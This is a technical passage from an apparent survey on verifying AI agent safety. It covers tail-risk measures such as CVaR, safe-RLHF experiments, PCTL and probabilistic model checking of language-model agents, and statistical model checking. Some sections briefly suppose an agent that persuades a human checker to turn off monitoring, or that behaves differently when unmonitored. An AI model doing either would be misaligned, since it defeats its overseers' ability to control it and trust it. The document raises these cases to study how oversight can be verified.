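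VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. Suppose two agents work independently and each has a 0.9% chance of losing 100 on a given day. Each has a 99% VaR of 0, because it loses nothing on 99.1% of days. The chance that at least one loses 100 is 1 − 0.991², or 1.8%, so their combined VaR is 100. The CVaR is 90 for each agent and about 101 for the pair, below the sum of 180.

VaR works even worse for a fleet. If a hundred such agents fail independently, the 99% VaR of their total loss is 400. If they are copies of one model that all fail on the same days, the fleet loses 10,000 on 0.9% of days, but its VaR is 0, so the fleet with the shared flaw looks safer. The CVaR is about 425 for the independent agents and 9,000 for the copies. Because CVaR is subadditive, the sum of the agents' individual CVaRs is an upper limit on the fleet's CVaR, however the failures are related.

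Such cases may be unusual in finance. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper, found that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications and concluded that coherence alone is no reason to replace it. Föllmer and Weber point out that VaR does not penalise diversification when losses jointly follow a normal distribution. But if an agent usually causes no loss and occasionally causes a large one, its losses are far from normally distributed and closely resemble those in the counterexample.

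Föllmer and Weber are also doubtful about positive homogeneity, because it means an acceptable position stays acceptable however much a bank scales it up. Entropic risk violates this axiom. If policy B's rare loss doubles to 200, its entropic risk at θ = 0.1 more than doubles, from 54 to 154. That may be an advantage for harms that become harder to absorb as they grow.

### Training agents on their worst runs

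In reinforcement learning, CVaR can be the objective itself or a constraint on an agent that maximises reward. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses it as a constraint for simulated robots. A neural network learns to predict the whole distribution of future cost, and the average of the distribution's highest quantiles estimates the CVaR. The training objective subtracts this estimate multiplied by a penalty weight, which rises when the CVaR of recent episodes is above the limit and falls when it is below.

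Their method had the lowest cost of six methods on 7 of 10 tasks, including one tie. On a task in which a four-legged robot must not go too fast, its cost was 3.57, while the others' costs ranged from 4.58 to 40.47. However, these are mean costs, which do not show whether the worst runs improved. The narrowest tail they tried was the worst 20%, and each result came from at most 150 test runs, too few to learn much about the worst 1%.

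Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, measured how harmful the worst answers were from a language model with three billion parameters. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train such models.) A second model scored each answer for harm, and they trained the language model to be helpful while improving on an earlier version's harm scores by a set margin. Their method can weight the quantiles of these scores in different ways. Weighting all quantiles equally gives the mean, putting all the weight on one quantile gives VaR, and spreading the weight equally over only the highest quantiles gives CVaR.

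With the CVaR weighting, the scoring model rated 97% of answers safe, compared with 93% under a limit on expected cost and 55% before safety training. The VaR weighting reached only 88%, and its results varied widely between training runs. Compared with the expected-cost limit, the CVaR weighting reduced costs in the tail but raised the mean cost and made the answers less helpful. Its advantage also shrank on a separate set of adversarial prompts, where a different model judged its answers less harmful in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied.

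*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used CVaR as the objective. Higher scores are better, so the worst cases are the answers with the lowest scores. One task for a very small model, with 70 million parameters, was to avoid harmful answers, and another was to write positive film reviews, scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the model's average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers.

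| Training | Avoiding harm: worst 20%; worst 80% | Film reviews: worst 20%; worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83; −2.38 | 0.52; 0.57 |
| On the worst 90% of answers | 5.57; 8.74 | 0.29; 0.89 |
| On the worst 10% of answers | 8.48; 9.14 | 0.66; 0.79 |

Training on the worst 10% gave the best results in the tail on both tasks. For film reviews, training on nearly all answers seems to have made the worst ones worse than before, although those scores varied by about 0.25 between repeated trainings. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so users can choose it after training. This model did about as well as models trained separately for each fraction. They knew of no generally accepted way to choose the fraction, and the narrowest tail they trained on was 10%.

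Their objective can also underweight rare harms, because it takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one prompt in a million always produced a disastrous answer, that prompt would have only a millionth of the weight in the objective, no matter how small a fraction of worst answers was used for each prompt.

One reason to avoid narrow tails in training is that they can waste samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a simple method that learns only from the worst 1% of outputs throws away the other 99%.

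A constraint can limit CVaR without being described as a CVaR limit. Entesari and Fazlyab wanted to retrain language models on new tasks without losing their safety training. For each of 5,000 safe example answers, they measured the drop D in the answer's log-probability relative to the original model. They wanted at most 5% of examples to have a D above 0.1. A count of violations is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, so they instead required the average of 10 × max(D, 0) to be at most 0.05. Setting η = 0 and α = 0.05 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that this requirement keeps the 95% CVaR of D at or below 0.1.

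They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with harmful examples making up half of the data. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 35% of 700 harmful test prompts. Ordinary training raised this to 64%, while training with the constraint left it at 36%. But the constraint also held back learning. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 17% to 63% under ordinary training, but only to 27% with the constraint. The constraint limits deterioration from a starting point, so a model that was already unsafe on a third of harmful prompts can satisfy it without becoming safer.

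### Plans that change halfway

Some plans that minimise CVaR at the start of a run no longer do so later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose an agent maintains a server that develops a fault in 1% of runs. After a fault, the agent can repair the server, which always costs 60, or restart it, which costs nothing 90% of the time and 100 otherwise. Runs without a fault cost nothing.

At the start, the worst 1% of runs are the ones with a fault. In those runs, restarting costs 10 on average and repairing costs 60, so restarting gives the lower 99% CVaR. If the agent recalculates the CVaR for the rest of the run after a fault, repairing looks better, because the worst 1% of restarts all cost 100. An agent that recalculates will therefore always repair, and its CVaR measured from the start will be 60 instead of 10. If its designer had certified the original plan against a limit of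 20, the agent's switch to the more cautious option would break that limit.

This is called time inconsistency. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* defines the opposite property, dynamic consistency, as requiring that judgements of risk do not contradict each other over time. Expected cost has this property because averaging the expected costs after each possible first step gives the expected cost over all runs. Entropic risk with a fixed θ has it for a similar reason. At θ = 0.1, repairing the server has the lower entropic risk both before and after the fault.

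One remedy is to calculate η at the start of the run and keep it fixed. The agent then minimises the expected value of max(C − η, 0), which requires it to track the cost so far, much as Lu and Yi's method tracks the remaining budget. In the server example the best η is 0, so after a fault the agent compares average costs of 10 and 60 and restarts as planned.

Another remedy is to work backwards from the last step, applying CVaR at each step to the risk calculated for the next. In *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) argue that risk over several periods needs its own treatment because new information arrives along the way, and describe measures that are easy to calculate step by step. With a step-by-step CVaR, judgements made at different times agree, but the result is harder to interpret. For example, restarting the server would have a risk of 100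 even at the start, although only one run in a thousand would lose anything.

### Very rare and very large losses

CVaR is still an average, so very rare events have little effect on it. An event that happens in one run in a million makes up one in 10,000 of the worst 1% of runs, so a loss L from that event adds only about L/10,000 to the 99% CVaR. A loss of 1,000 adds 0.1, which a policy could offset by making its ordinary accidents slightly less severe.

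A CVaR for the worst millionth of runs would count L in full, but nobody could estimate it from a moderate number of tests. Even the 99% CVaR is hard to estimate. With 10,000 test runs, the estimate depends on the worst 100, and the one-in-a-million event has about a 1% chance of appearing. The estimate omits the event if it doesn't appear, but if it does, it is one of the 100 and adds about L/100, which is a hundred times too much. The difficulty remains when a neural network predicts the distribution. Keswani and colleagues derived a limit on the resulting error that is proportional to 1/√α, so it is ten times larger for the worst 1% than for the mean, and a thousand times larger for the worst millionth.

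Entropic risk can be much more sensitive to rare events. If the one-in-a-million loss is 1,000 and there are no other losses, the entropic risk at θ = 0.1 is 862. If the loss is 100 instead, the entropic risk is only 0.2. A tenfold difference in the assumed loss changes the result by a factor of about 4,000. Estimates of the loss from an event that has never happened are quite likely to differ tenfold.

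In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows, and the mean of the tail may not exist. Suppose the probability of losing more than x is 1/xᵃ for every x above 1. With a = 2, the 99% VaR is 10 and the CVaR is 20. With a = 1.1, they are 66 and 724. With a = 1, the VaR is 100 but the CVaR is infinite. Any sample still has a finite average, so an estimate can look reasonable during testing and then keep rising as more runs are added. Entropic risk is infinite for every value of a. Keswani and colleagues assume that the mean exists when they derive a limit on the violation probability for heavy tails. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) calculates confidence intervals for measures like these, but it can give only a lower limit for the mean of a quantity with no known maximum. The same problem affects the CVaR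 of an unbounded loss.

People disagree about how large a loss human extinction would be. Someone counting only people alive today might put it at about eight billion lives. Including future generations might make it millions of times higher, and the CVaR would rise by the same factor. If the loss were infinite, every policy with any chance of causing extinction would have the same infinite CVaR, even if some were safer than others. The probability of extinction may be just as uncertain. Föllmer and Weber discuss Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities are unavailable or do not even make sense. A measure calculated from a single distribution leaves out this uncertainty.

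Even so, CVaR is a clear improvement on VaR and on the mean. If losses are never negative and the CVaR is at most d, a loss of L > d has probability at most αd/L. With a 99% CVaR of at most 2, a loss of a million can happen in at most 1 run in 50 million. A limit of 2 on the mean loss would allow it in 1 run in 500,000, and a limit of 2 on the 99% VaR would allow it in 1 run in 100.

The difficulty of estimating CVaR is a poor reason to go back to VaR. VaR is easier to estimate because it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it, which are the losses a safety engineer most needs to know about. Föllmer and Weber accept that CVaR lacks VaR's statistical robustness, but say that CVaR is meant to be sensitive to the tail. If the CVaR estimate keeps rising as testing continues, that is a useful warning, which engineers might never get from VaR.

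Dilution is a good reason to use more than one limit. Krokhmal and colleagues suggest using several CVaR constraints at different levels to shape the distribution of losses, so a designer could limit the 99% CVaR to control ordinary accidents and the 99.99% CVaR to control rarer ones. A separate limit on probability is better for extinction, which either happens or does not. If extinction has probability p and loss L, and there are no other losses, the CVaR is pL/α as long as p is at most α. Limiting p therefore has the same effect as limiting the CVaR, without requiring anyone to agree on L.

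## Probabilistic temporal logic and exact model checking

Expected costs, chance constraints and tail measures usually reduce a run to a total, which leaves out the order of events. For example, an agent that handles invoices might have to wait for a manager's approval before paying each one. If it pays first and the manager approves afterwards, the run still contains one payment and one approval, so counting them cannot distinguish it from a run in the correct order. Timing matters too, because a ten-minute server outage is a smaller problem than one that lasts until the next day.

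Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about order and time. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, adds limits on probability. A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates whether a PCTL formula is true of a model of a system. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces this kind of checking to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct.

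### Writing requirements in PCTL

An engineer first labels the states of a Markov chain with simple facts, such as "paid" or "harm". These labels can be combined with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). The operator P then limits the probability of a certain kind of run. The formula

P≤p [ path formula ]

is true in a state if a run that starts there fulfils the path formula with probability at most p. The engineer can also use ≥, < or > in place of ≤. The most common path formulas are these:

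| Path formula | A run fulfils it if |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true in the next state ("next") |
| a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a is true in every state before that ("until") |
| a U≤k b | the same, with b becoming true within k steps |
| F b | b becomes true at some point ("eventually") |
| F≤k b | b becomes true within k steps |
| G a | a is true in every state ("always") |

"Eventually" is a special case of "until", since F b means the same as "true U b".

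A limit on harm with a deadline is the easiest requirement to write. "The agent causes harm within 50 steps with probability at most 0.01" becomes

P≤0.01 [ F≤50 harm ].

The rule about invoices is trickier. An obvious attempt is ¬paid U approved, but "until" requires the approval to happen eventually. If the manager refuses and the agent rightly never pays, the run would count as a violation. The manual page PRISM's *The P operator* describes a "weak until", written W, which avoids this problem because ¬paid W approved is also true of a run in which neither event ever happens. If the rule must hold in at least 99.9% of runs, the requirement is

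P≥0.999 [ ¬paid W approved ].

Even this formula has a gap if the agent handles several invoices in one run. The first approval satisfies the formula for the whole run, whatever the agent pays afterwards. The engineer would need separate labels for each invoice.

A third requirement might be that whenever the agent causes an outage, it restores service within 10 steps with probability at least 0.98. This needs one P inside another:

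P≥1 [ G (outage → P≥0.98 [ F≤10 restored ]) ].

The inner limit applies separately to every outage state the agent can reach. If the agent recovered from one kind of outage only half the time, it would therefore break the requirement, however rare that outage was. It could still meet a limit on its average recovery rate.

### A chain solved by hand

An example agent has four states. From "work" it moves to "done" with probability 0.899, to "check" with probability 0.1 and to "harm" with probability 0.001. From "check" it returns to "work" with probability 0.99 or moves to "harm" with probability 0.01. A run ends at "done" or "harm".

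Let x be the probability of eventually reaching "harm" from "work", and y the same probability from "check". Then

x = 0.001 + 0.1y

y = 0.01 + 0.99x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.901x = 0.002, so x is 2/901, or about 0.0022. In "work", where every run begins, the formula P≤0.01 [ F harm ] is therefore true and P≤0.001 [ F harm ] is false. Half of the harm comes from the checks, which are rare but ten times as dangerous, so the one-in-a-thousand chance of harm per step in "work" understates the risk of a whole run.

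The value of y is about 0.0122, so P≤0.01 [ F harm ] is false in "check". The guarantee holds at the start of a run but fails once the agent begins a check. To require the guarantee throughout a run, an engineer can nest it inside another formula, as in the outage example. A model checker evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. It first finds the states where the inner formula is true, here "work" and "done", and then calculates the probability that a run stays in them. In this chain that probability is 0.899, because every run that leaves them goes to "check" or "harm".

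With a step limit, the probability of reaching "harm" can be computed by repeated substitution alone. With no steps left, it is zero from both "work" and "check". Substituting these zeros into the right-hand sides of the equations gives the one-step probabilities, 0.001 from "work" and 0.01 from "check". Substituting those gives 0.002 from "work" for two steps. For four steps it is 0.0022, already close to the probability without a step limit.

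Model checkers often use this method, called value iteration, when there are too many equations to solve directly. However, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, warn that the usual rule for stopping it does not guarantee an accurate answer. For example, a state might lead to "harm" with probability 0.000001, to "done" with the same probability, and otherwise back to itself. The true probability of eventual harm is one half. But the first round gives 0.000001, so a program that stops when a round changes the answer by less than 0.00001 would return a result 500,000 times too low. A sound method also calculates an upper bound, starting from 1, and continues until the upper and lower bounds nearly meet. Some tools can also work in exact fractions, such as 2/901, to avoid rounding errors.

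### Agents with unknown intentions

The four-state chain describes an agent whose policy is already fixed. If the policy is unknown, the model is an MDP, and a model checker calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of harm over all possible policies. A formula such as P≤0.01 [ F harm ] is true of an MDP only if the probability of harm is at most 0.01 under every policy.

For the file-tidying agent in the first section, the highest probability of ruin is 1.96% and the lowest is 0.50%. A limit of 2% therefore holds for every policy, including those that choose at random, take the whole history into account, or try to ruin as many files as possible. Nobody has to know the agent's goals or predict its next move. The limit holds even if the agent is much more intelligent than the person who wrote the model, as long as it has only the actions listed in the model and those actions have the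 stated effects.

The maximum can also reveal dangers that are not obvious from single actions. Suppose the four-state agent can also ask for a check in "work", which moves it to "check" with certainty. Asking never causes harm directly, but an agent that always asks will face one 1% risk after another until it reaches "harm". The highest probability of eventual harm is therefore 1, and the highest within 50 steps is about 22%. Security researchers look for attacks in the same way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an early study in which model checking produced unexpected command sequences that could best reveal a bank customer's PIN.

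The maximum probability of a bad state over all policies is sometimes too pessimistic. Hensel and colleagues give the example of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In an ordinary MDP, the policy may depend on the full state, including the secret code, so the worst-case policy wins at once. A partially observable MDP restricts policies to what the player can see. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether all such policies keep the probability of a bad state below a limit, so tools compute approximate bounds instead.

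A more common problem is that the worst case really is terrible. If an agent has permission to delete a database, one possible policy is to delete it immediately, so the maximum probability of deletion is 1. An engineer can then either remove the permission, so that the limit holds under every policy, or determine the agent's actual policy and check the resulting Markov chain.

### Tools and the size of the model

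The best-known probabilistic model checkers are PRISM, whose development Oxford researchers lead, and Storm, which Hensel and colleagues released as open-source software in 2017. Users describe the model in a small programming language and enter queries. For example, the PRISM query Pmax=? [ F "harm" ] returns the highest probability of harm over all policies.

People have used these tools on airbags, pacemakers, satellites and railways. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that analysing one fault-tolerant circuit design exposed an error in an earlier analysis. In another project, the control software of mobile robots in offices and care homes ran the calculations repeatedly to update the robots' plans as their maps changed.

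The main practical obstacle is state-space explosion. The number of calculations grows only moderately with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Hensel and colleagues note that a model checker can find that the property holds, find that it doesn't, or run out of time or memory.

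Model checkers can handle much larger models when the states have regular structure. Researchers checked models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states by storing them as decision diagrams, which record repeated patterns only once. Storm can also merge states that behave identically, or group states more coarsely and calculate upper and lower bounds. Text has far less regular structure, and a model that chooses from 100,000 tokens can produce 10¹⁰⁰ different passages of 20 tokens.

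When a model exceeds a probability limit, a single bad run may not be enough to explain why. In the four-state chain, going straight from "work" to "harm" has probability 0.001, which does not exceed a limit of 0.001. The total exceeds the limit only when the runs through "check" are added. Instead of collecting runs, Storm can find the smallest part of the model's description that is enough to break the limit.

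### What PCTL cannot express

Basic PCTL can limit only probabilities. PRISM also lets a user limit the expected value of an accumulated quantity, for example by requiring an average completion time of at most 10, as PRISM's *Property specification* explains. Storm can also check a chance constraint on the total of such a quantity. It does this by solving a series of problems on a smaller model whose state leaves out the running total.

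PCTL can limit the probability that losses exceed a given threshold, but it has no operator for the average loss in the worst 1% of runs, which is a conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extended the exact analysis of MDPs to CVaR for those two kinds of outcome, and *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) works with the whole distribution of total reward instead of its mean. There may be no general method for CVaR, however. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) showed that deciding whether an MDP's total can meet a CVaR threshold is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether certain number sequences ever become negative. Mathematicians had worked on that problem for decades without finding a general algorithm.

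PCTL also cannot compare runs with each other. For example, a safety engineer might want to know whether an agent is equally likely to cause harm when monitored and when unmonitored. PCTL can compare each probability with a fixed number, but not with the other probability. Requirements that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic for probabilistic hyperproperties and a method for checking them on Markov chains.

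For a single chain, an engineer could calculate both probabilities and subtract. An MDP is harder because the policy that maximizes one probability may not minimize the other. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended HyperPCTL to MDPs and proved that no algorithm can check every formula if policies may be random and remember the past. The problem becomes solvable if policies are deterministic and depend only on the present state. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) found the same obstacle with a different logic and gave methods that can prove or refute some of its formulas.

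More recently, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, studied a simpler class of properties, which only relate the probabilities of particular events, such as whether an agent can reach two targets with equal probability. Their program solved these problems orders of magnitude faster than general solvers. Comparing monitored and unmonitored behaviour seems to be a problem of this simpler kind.

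### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies exact model checking to agents run by language models. The tool starts from an MDP of the task. It describes the initial state to the language model in words and asks for an action. A parser turns the answer into one of the permitted actions, or into a default if the answer makes no sense. The tool then adds every state that action could lead to and repeats the process for each new state. When no new states appear, the result is a Markov chain, and Storm calculates the probability of harm.

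They tested five small models on three tasks. In the taxi task, the agent must reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. In Frozen Lake, it must cross a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the stock-market task, it tries to increase its capital without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome for each model and for a conventional policy trained by reinforcement learning.

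| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n (E4B) | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading. The tool found that the agent could reach only four squares, and the frisbee is six moves from the start. The agent was safe because it never got near its goal. An "until" formula requiring it to stay out of the water until it reached the frisbee would have given a probability of zero. DeepSeek's score in the taxi task also depends partly on how the parser handled two invalid answers in only six states.

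These models were far weaker than today's, so the scores matter less than the method. Querying the language model took most of the time. DeepSeek, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours to cover 17 states of Frozen Lake, while the trained policy took less than a second. Better hardware would help, but a task with millions of states would still require millions of queries.

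The method also assumes that the agent is memoryless, so its action depends only on the current state. Gross and colleagues enforced this by giving the language model a fresh prompt for every state, and they fixed the random seeds so that it always gave the same answer. The guarantee would not apply to an ordinary agent, which sees its earlier actions and their results, even if it used the same model for the same task. Random answers would be easier to handle in principle, because a checker could include each action's probability in the chain, as researchers have done for other random policies. However, the software that ran the models did not provide these probabilities.

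Another approach is to build a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far and each transition adds a token, with the probability that the language model gives it. Because the state includes the history, the transition probabilities can depend on all the earlier text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks PCTL formulas on a bounded version of such a chain, and *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses PCTL to analyse how likely a language model is to reach harmful output. The chain has to be bounded because even ten options per token give 10²⁰ possible passages of 20 tokens.

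*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) avoids querying a language model in every state by having it write a much smaller policy. The language model receives the MDP and the PCTL requirement and writes all the weights of a small neural network, without any training. The network chooses the actions, and Storm checks whether the resulting policy meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the language model receives the calculated probability and some of the network's decisions, and edits the weights.

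Gross tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Frozen Lake, a stock market and a taxi that has to carry passengers and refuel. In all 18 runs, the first network already achieved the best possible probability of success, which is 82% on Frozen Lake and 100% on the other two. These results are much better than those from 2025, but the language models are also much stronger, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the method.

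The taxi experiments show why it is worth checking the policy itself rather than its accuracy in individual states. Two of the networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both of their jobs every time, because they never entered the states where their mistakes mattered. Gross then added a requirement that the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until both jobs are done:

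P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ].

In one run, the first network met this requirement. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% but reduced its probability of meeting the requirement to zero. One round of feedback from the model checker repaired the network, and all six runs ended with a network that met the requirement.

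The guarantees did not always extend to a slightly different task. When Gross checked six networks designed for two jobs on a three-job version of the task, four completed all three jobs with certainty and two never did. The original formula covered only events up to the end of the second job. The experiments were small, with at most 16,496 states and networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

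Work of this kind is rare. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Thirteen were formally based on temporal logic, but only one, the runtime monitor ProbGuard, was based on probabilistic methods. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the review omits the 2025 tool by Gross and colleagues. A repeat of the search also found eleven more studies that met the criteria, including the monitor AgentGuard.

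The review identifies specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. PCTL is a different language, but the invoice example suggests that similar mistakes are easy to make in it, and a model checker won't catch them because it only checks the formula it is given.

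### The proof concerns the model

An exact result is exact only for the model, and Hensel and colleagues point out that the model's probabilities are often approximations based on data. If an engineer estimated the 1% risk of a check in the four-state chain from a sample of past checks, the estimate may be wrong. The final guarantee is no more certain than that estimate, so it again carries the δ that exact calculation was supposed to remove.

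Parametric model checking shows how much such an error would matter. The engineer replaces the uncertain number with a symbol, here h for the probability that a check leads to harm. The probability of eventual harm is then

(0.001 + 0.1h) / (0.9 + 0.1h),

which stays at or below 0.01 as long as h is at most about 0.08. The limit would therefore survive an eightfold error in the estimate. Similar methods can take a range for each probability and calculate the worst case. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe work that includes the errors of a neural network's perception in the model of a robot or a partly automated car.

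None of these methods helps with an outcome that is missing from the model. Suppose the four-state agent can send messages during a check and persuades the person doing the check to turn off the monitoring. The model has no state for this, so every calculation gives it a probability of zero. Even the maximum over all policies leaves it out, because those policies can choose only the actions in the model. Such omissions are especially worrying with a very capable agent, which may find actions its designers never thought of, and they are a serious problem for proposals to base AI safety on mathematical proof.

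Engineers can list the states of a communication protocol or an airbag with some confidence, because they designed most of the system themselves. There is no comparable list of states for an agent that reads email, runs programs and deals with people. Its developers can observe many runs, but they cannot write out everything it might do.

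## Statistical model checking: guarantees from sampled runs

In statistical model checking, a tester runs the agent in situations drawn independently from a stated distribution, records whether each run is a violation, and uses the number of violations to calculate an upper bound on the violation probability. The method needs only these runs, so the tester doesn't have to list the agent's states or know how it chooses its actions. However, the bound holds only with confidence 1 − δ.

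Younes and Simmons (2002) proposed the method in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* for systems too complicated for exact calculation. They wrote their requirements in a logic related to PCTL in which every "until" has a time limit, because each simulated run must end. A tester can therefore check whether the probability of harm within 50 steps is at most 0.01, but without further knowledge of the system, no number of finite runs can show that harm will never occur.

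Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) showed in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* how much memory sampling saves. Their test case was the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which people around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. With 10 philosophers, the exact model checker PRISM took 12 seconds and sampling took 125. With 25, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while sampling took 531. At 30, PRISM ran out of memory, but the sampling tool, which stores only one run at a time, handled as many as 100.

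### How many runs a bound needs

Suppose n independent runs contain k violations, so the observed rate is k/n. A bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that this rate is off by w or more from the true violation probability p:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ w) ≤ 2 exp(−2nw²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the number of runs:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2w²).

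For a precision w of 0.001 at 95% confidence, that is 3.69/0.000002, or about 1.84 million runs. Precision is expensive, because making w ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Confidence is cheap. Lowering δ from 5% to one in ten billion, the value that Hérault and colleagues used, takes only 6.4 times as many. (They used a looser form of the bound, which asks for eight times as many runs as Okamoto's.)

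Okamoto's bound is needlessly wide when violations are rare, because its width is the same for every violation probability although the count varies much less when violations are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each count. If 12 of 10,000 runs are violations, the 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 0.21%. The upper end is the violation probability at which 12 or fewer violations would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the probability at which 12 or more would. Okamoto's bound on the same data has an upper end of 1.48%. Clopper–Pearson needs fewer runs even in its worst case, a violation probability of one half. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give 9,701 runs for a precision of 0.01 at 95% confidence, against 18,445 for Okamoto, and recommend against using Okamoto's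 bound to estimate probabilities.

If no run is a violation, the upper limit has a simple formula. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants only an upper limit can rule out every p for which this chance is below δ, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), or approximately ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so n clean runs show that the violation probability is at most about 3/n. The guarantee for the email agent in the first section, at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. Okamoto's bound gives a limit of 0.7% for the same runs, seventy times higher. A test designed to tolerate one violation needs about 4.74/ε runs instead of 3/ε, or 47,400 for the email agent.

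Thirty thousand runs are easy for a simulated protocol but not for an agent built on a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation of many simple agents, before and after a language model took control of one of them. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds before the change and 8,917 seconds after it. At the slower speed, 30,000 runs would take about five months. Twenty runs were enough only because the quantity of interest barely varied and the required interval was wide.

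### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes many of them on agents that are obviously safe or dangerous. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, stops sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Younes and Simmons chose it for statistical model checking because it needs few runs on average.

The tester picks two rates, the limit ε and a lower rate p₀ at which the agent ought to pass. After n runs with k violations, the tester calculates how much better ε explains the record than p₀ does:

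R = [εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / [p₀ᵏ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

Two error rates set the stopping thresholds. Let δ be the allowed chance of passing an agent whose violation probability is ε or more, and β the allowed chance of failing one at p₀ or less. The agent fails once R reaches (1 − δ)/β and passes once R falls to δ/(1 − β). Otherwise testing continues. (The thresholds are slightly approximate. With both error rates at 5%, the true ones can be up to 5.3%.)

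With ε at 1%, p₀ at 0.5% and both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Each violation doubles R, and each clean run lowers it by about half a percent. An agent with no violations passes after 585 runs, and each violation adds about 138 more. Five violations in the first hundred runs fail it. For an agent with a true violation rate of 0.5%, the test reaches a verdict after roughly 1,700 runs on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 3,100.

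The test offers no guarantee between p₀ and ε, where either verdict is acceptable. Younes and Simmons centred this gap on the limit, so an agent slightly over the limit may pass. Here the gap's upper edge is at the limit, which is safer for a guarantee. Some gap is unavoidable, because distinguishing 0.999% from 1.001% would take an enormous number of runs.

### Watching the results come in

Wald's test allows the tester to check the results after every run because its thresholds account for the repeated checks. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for them. Suppose a team tests the email agent for 30,000 runs and sees one violation, so the ordinary 95% upper limit is too high. The team continues to 47,400 runs and sees no more violations, and the limit is now just low enough.

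Each of those calculations assumes that the number of runs was chosen in advance, but the team chose the second number based on the results it had already seen. An agent whose true rate is just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first look, 7.6% by the second, and 9.4% by a third at 63,000 runs. If the team may extend the test indefinitely, such an agent will almost certainly pass eventually.

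*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For some violation probabilities, recomputing a standard high-confidence interval, such as Clopper–Pearson, indefinitely as runs accumulate is certain to produce an interval that excludes the true probability at some point. The paper identifies this mistake in most published methods for MDPs with unknown probabilities, which sample, calculate, and sample again until the answer is precise enough. The mistake invalidates those methods' correctness proofs.

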